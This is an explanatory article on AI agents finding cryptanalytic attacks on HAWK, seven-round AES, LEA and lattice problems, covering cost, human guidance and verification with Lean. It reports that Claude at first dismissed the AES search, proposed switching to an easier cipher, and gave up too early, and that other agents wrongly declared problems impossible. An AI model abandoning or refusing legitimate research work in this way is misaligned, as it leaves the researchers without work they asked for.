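One attack was on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that NIST is considering as a standard because it should withstand quantum computers. To break it, an attacker has to find the rotation that turns one lattice into another, which is a case of the lattice isomorphism problem. Every lattice stays the same when each point moves to the opposite side of the origin, and some have further symmetries. A square grid, for example, also stays the same when it turns by 90 degrees. Researchers had proved that an attacker could use a further symmetry against HAWK if it could be found efficiently, but nobody knew whether HAWK's lattice had such a symmetry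 until Mythos found one.

The attack halves the effective key size, so HAWK would need keys twice as long for the same security and would lose much of its appeal. For the smallest version, HAWK-256, the expected number of operations needed to find the secret key falls from 2^64 to 2^38. At a billion operations per second, finding the key would take less than five minutes instead of almost 600 years. HAWK-256 exists only as a target for cryptanalysts (The Hacker News, 2026). The versions meant for real use, HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024, remain impractical to break.

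The work took about 60 hours and roughly $100,000 in model use. Several agents worked together and had access to Python, Sage and published papers. The person in charge knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on managing the project, such as how to keep track of ideas and which libraries to use for checking. One agent had rejected the decisive idea as infeasible. A second found a way to make it work, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed.

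A benchmark would probably have recorded the first agent's run as a failure to find the attack. Benchmarks also allow far less work than the HAWK attack took. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026), a study of six leading models on 240 security challenges, caps each attempt at $3. The HAWK attack cost about 33,000 times as much.

### Seven rounds of AES

The second attack is on a version of AES-128, the most widely used cipher of its kind, reduced from ten rounds to seven. The best earlier attacks of this type are meet-in-the-middle attacks, which look up intermediate values in a huge table. At one stage, the attacker had to do a separate lookup for each of 256 possible values of an unknown. Mythos devised a fingerprint that is the same for all 256, so one lookup is enough.

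A simpler case shows why such a fingerprint is possible. If you add the same unknown number to 40 and 55, both results are unknown, but their difference is still 15. The AES fingerprint is much more complicated and takes longer to compute, which offsets part of the saving. With some further improvements, the attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one. It still needs about 2^105 messages chosen by the attacker, so nobody can carry it out, and it doesn't affect the full cipher.

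At first, Claude wouldn't seriously try to find an attack, writing that there was nothing easy to find in the most studied block cipher in existence. A researcher replied that models tend to consider the problem impossible and need prompting, and later asked why Claude didn't attack seven rounds. Over the next three days, the researcher sent only three more substantive messages, in which they told Claude to stop looking for simple attacks, rejected its proposal to switch to another cipher, and again asked for hard findings. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, Willison (2026) sees encouragement not to give up as the main human contribution.

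These messages corrected Claude's choice of target but contained no cryptography. Each time, Claude had given up too early or settled for something easier. The agents that attacked Keccak made a similar mistake when they declared the six-round problem impossible. In both cases, the model could find the attack but misjudged whether it was worth looking for.

Checking the AES attack took longer than finding it. Mythos developed the idea in about a week, producing a billion tokens. Two Anthropic researchers, who were not cryptographers, then needed nearly a month to convince themselves that the method was right. Model use for this attack cost about $100,000, not counting the researchers' time.

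The HAWK attack was easier to check because a program can run it from start to finish. The same is true of a later attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices. The best published attack needed 2^98 pairs of messages. The attack Mythos found needs fewer than 2^30 encrypted messages and less than an hour on a desktop computer, so anyone can test it by picking a random key and seeing whether the attack recovers it.

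In all this work, programs did the exact calculations, and the hard part was finding a symmetry or a fingerprint that nobody had noticed. The results are therefore strong evidence that errors in long arithmetic need not stop a model that has good tools, but not that the model could manage without them. Mythos tested its ideas on both HAWK and AES with computational experiments, where a wrong digit could have made a good idea look bad.

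### Lattice proofs that a computer checked

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattices with results from an internal research version of Claude. The main one describes a quantum algorithm for problems underlying the security of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two US standards designed to withstand quantum computers. The other three strengthen the theoretical case for slower systems based on lattices with less structure.

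The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time of the new algorithm, leaving out smaller factors, as

n^(poly(k) × log n),

where k is the number of components in the lattice, n is the size of each, and poly(k) is some polynomial in k. For a fixed k, this grows much more slowly than an exponential function. With every constant set to 1 for illustration, and logarithms to base 2, raising n from 256 to 1,024 takes the cost from 2^64 to 2^100, whereas 2^n would go from 2^256 to 2^1024.

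The standards don't grow this way, however. They keep n at 256 and become stronger by increasing k, which is in the exponent. The constants are also huge. Even for the smallest versions, the attack would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, and the best earlier attacks are much faster. The review group expects improvements but doesn't know whether they will ever make the attack practical. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic has become somewhat less confident in the mathematics behind the two standards over the long run.

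An attack that needs this much computation can't be tested by running it, so it has to be judged by its proof. Proofs were a weak point for language models in 2025. Among the AICrypto problems, Wang and colleagues found several answers that stretched a short random string x into a longer one by methods such as writing it twice, with the claim that nobody could efficiently tell the result from a truly random string. Anyone can do so by comparing the two halves, which would match in a random 256-bit string with a probability of only 1 in 2^128. On another problem, 15 of the 17 models constructed a correct encryption scheme, but none gave a complete proof that it was secure.

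About a year and a half later, the internal Claude model proved new research results, and Anthropic also published the proofs in Lean. Lean checks every logical step, much as Python carries every digit, so a slip in a long proof can't go unnoticed. It confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement of the result. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that AI models then compared these statements with the papers. This comparison matters because a correct proof of the wrong statement is useless, as is a correct z3 solution to the wrong equation.

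Anthropic shared drafts with independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November, two weeks before publication. A review group of 21 cryptographers then worked out what the results meant for the standards, and used AI models to improve the attack and estimate its cost. The group doesn't discuss what the discovery cost or how much people guided it, so the July attacks remain the better evidence on human involvement.
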